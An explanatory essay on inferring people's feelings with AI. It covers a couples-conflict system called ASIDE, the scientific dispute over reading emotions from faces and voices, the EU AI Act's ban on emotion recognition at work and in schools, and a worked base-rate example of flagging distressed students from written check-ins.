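No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether consulting a chatbot makes people more accurate about what a particular person they know thinks or feels. Zhang and colleagues came closest, with a system that also involves the other person.

The research started with a complaint from people who had used AI after a conflict over text. One woman's partner had consulted a chatbot that had only his side of the story, and she said it kept making the conflict worse. She feared ending up with "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other."

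The system, ASIDE, turns a couple's past argument into a cartoon scene with thought bubbles that contain the AI's guesses. Working alone, each partner corrects the guesses about their own thoughts and then edits the guesses about the other's. Afterwards they watch the scene together. For each message, they see what one of them felt next to what the other had assumed. The order of the edits matters, because when an early version had people interpret their partner first, one admitted, "I was writing what I felt, not what he felt."

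Ten couples tried the system on real conflicts and said it helped them see their argument from outside and find specific misunderstandings. The trial was too small and informal to show that the system works better than an ordinary conversation. The system could also introduce errors, because someone may accept a fluent description of their feelings that isn't quite true. But if it guesses wrong about a partner, the partner is there to dispute the guess, which would go unchallenged in an ordinary chat with an AI.

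### Faces and voices

Employers and schools may also want to infer feelings, often from a face or voice, but scientists disagree about how far this is possible. The best-known criticism is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but the review concludes that the link is too weak for anyone to read an emotion from a face alone. An employee may scowl because she is concentrating, or keep a straight face while angry. Facial expressions also differ between cultures and situations.

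Others have since defended a closer link between expressions and feelings. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning on millions of online videos and found that certain expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world. This is evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary, but it doesn't settle whether software can read an individual's feelings, because the videos show people's situations and not what they felt. El-Tawil and colleagues found a similar gap between how excited speakers sounded and how excited they said they were.

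### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, which explains the reasons for the ban, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of inferring emotions and the power that employers and schools hold over people.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the wording of the ban did not change. Emotion recognition elsewhere, for example in shops, is generally legal but counts as high-risk. The amendment postponed the duties for such high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's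 *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so they do not yet apply in December 2026.

The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

| Use | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | Banned |
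| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | Not banned |
| An employer infers job applicants' emotions | Banned |
| A school infers students' interest and attention | Banned |
| An employer looks for burnout or depression | Banned, despite the medical exception |
| A system helps an autistic employee with colleagues' emotions | Allowed as a medical use |
| A system detects that a pilot is tired | Not an emotion, so not covered |

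The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or way of moving. That includes typing rhythm but not the words typed. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is harmless, a program that identifies the tone of an article. But by the same reasoning, the ban does not cover an employer who uses a language model to infer from staff emails who is unhappy, although it does cover one who infers this from their voices.

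El-Tawil and colleagues found that text is often better evidence of feelings than voice. But models that read text also make many mistakes, and an employee has no more power to dispute a conclusion drawn from her emails than one drawn from her face. Data-protection law still applies to both. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data-protection authority told Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

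The law is also unclear about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Commission reads it as doing so, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the article mentions only emotions. The Forum gives the example of a system that infers from an employee's face in video calls that she means to resign.

### When few people are distressed

Suppose a university uses a language model to read weekly written check-ins from 10,000 students and flag those in serious distress. The system reads only text, so the emotion ban would not cover it. Suppose also that 200 students (2%) are in serious distress, and that the system flags 90% of them and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. These figures are made up, and a real system might do better or worse.

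The system flags 180 of the 200 distressed students. It also flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 students. Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right:

share of flags that are right = (s × p) / [s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)] = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 15.5%

Here s is the share of distressed students whom the system flags, t is the share of other students whom it correctly leaves unflagged, and p is the share of all students who are in distress. About 84% of the flags are false. A tutor who hears that the system is "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged student is 90% likely to be in distress is overconfident by about 75 percentage points, even if the advertised accuracy is correct. Accuracy is also a poor measure of such a system, because one that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 98% of students.

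Suppose the university sets a stricter threshold, so that the system flags only 60% of distressed students but just 1% of the others.

| Threshold | Distressed students found | Distressed students missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 180 | 20 | 980 | 15.5% |
| Strict | 120 | 80 | 98 | 55% |

The strict threshold looks far better to staff because more than half of their calls reach someone who needs help, but it misses 60 more students in serious distress than the looser one. To find those 60, the university must accept 882 more false flags, or about 15 for each additional student found.

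Whether the lenient threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens after a student is flagged. If someone makes a friendly 20-minute phone call, the lenient threshold takes a little over 300 extra hours of staff time, which seems reasonable if even one of the 60 students is at risk of suicide. If a flag leads to a compulsory assessment or a note on the student's record, 882 mistakes are a serious harm in themselves, and students may learn to write cheerful check-ins to avoid being flagged.

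Missed cases can also make staff complacent. Suppose a tutor has seen a student crying and thinks there is a 50% chance that he is in serious distress. If the check-in doesn't flag him, and the tutor's evidence is independent of it, that chance should fall only to 10% under the lenient threshold and 29% under the strict one, so the tutor should still call him.

A second check helps if it brings new information. If counsellors phoned all 1,160 flagged students and judged them with the same 90% accuracy, and their mistakes were independent of the system's, they would keep 162 distressed students and 98 others on the list, so 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. They would also wrongly reassure 18 distressed students whom the system had flagged. A second language model reading the same check-ins would probably help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.
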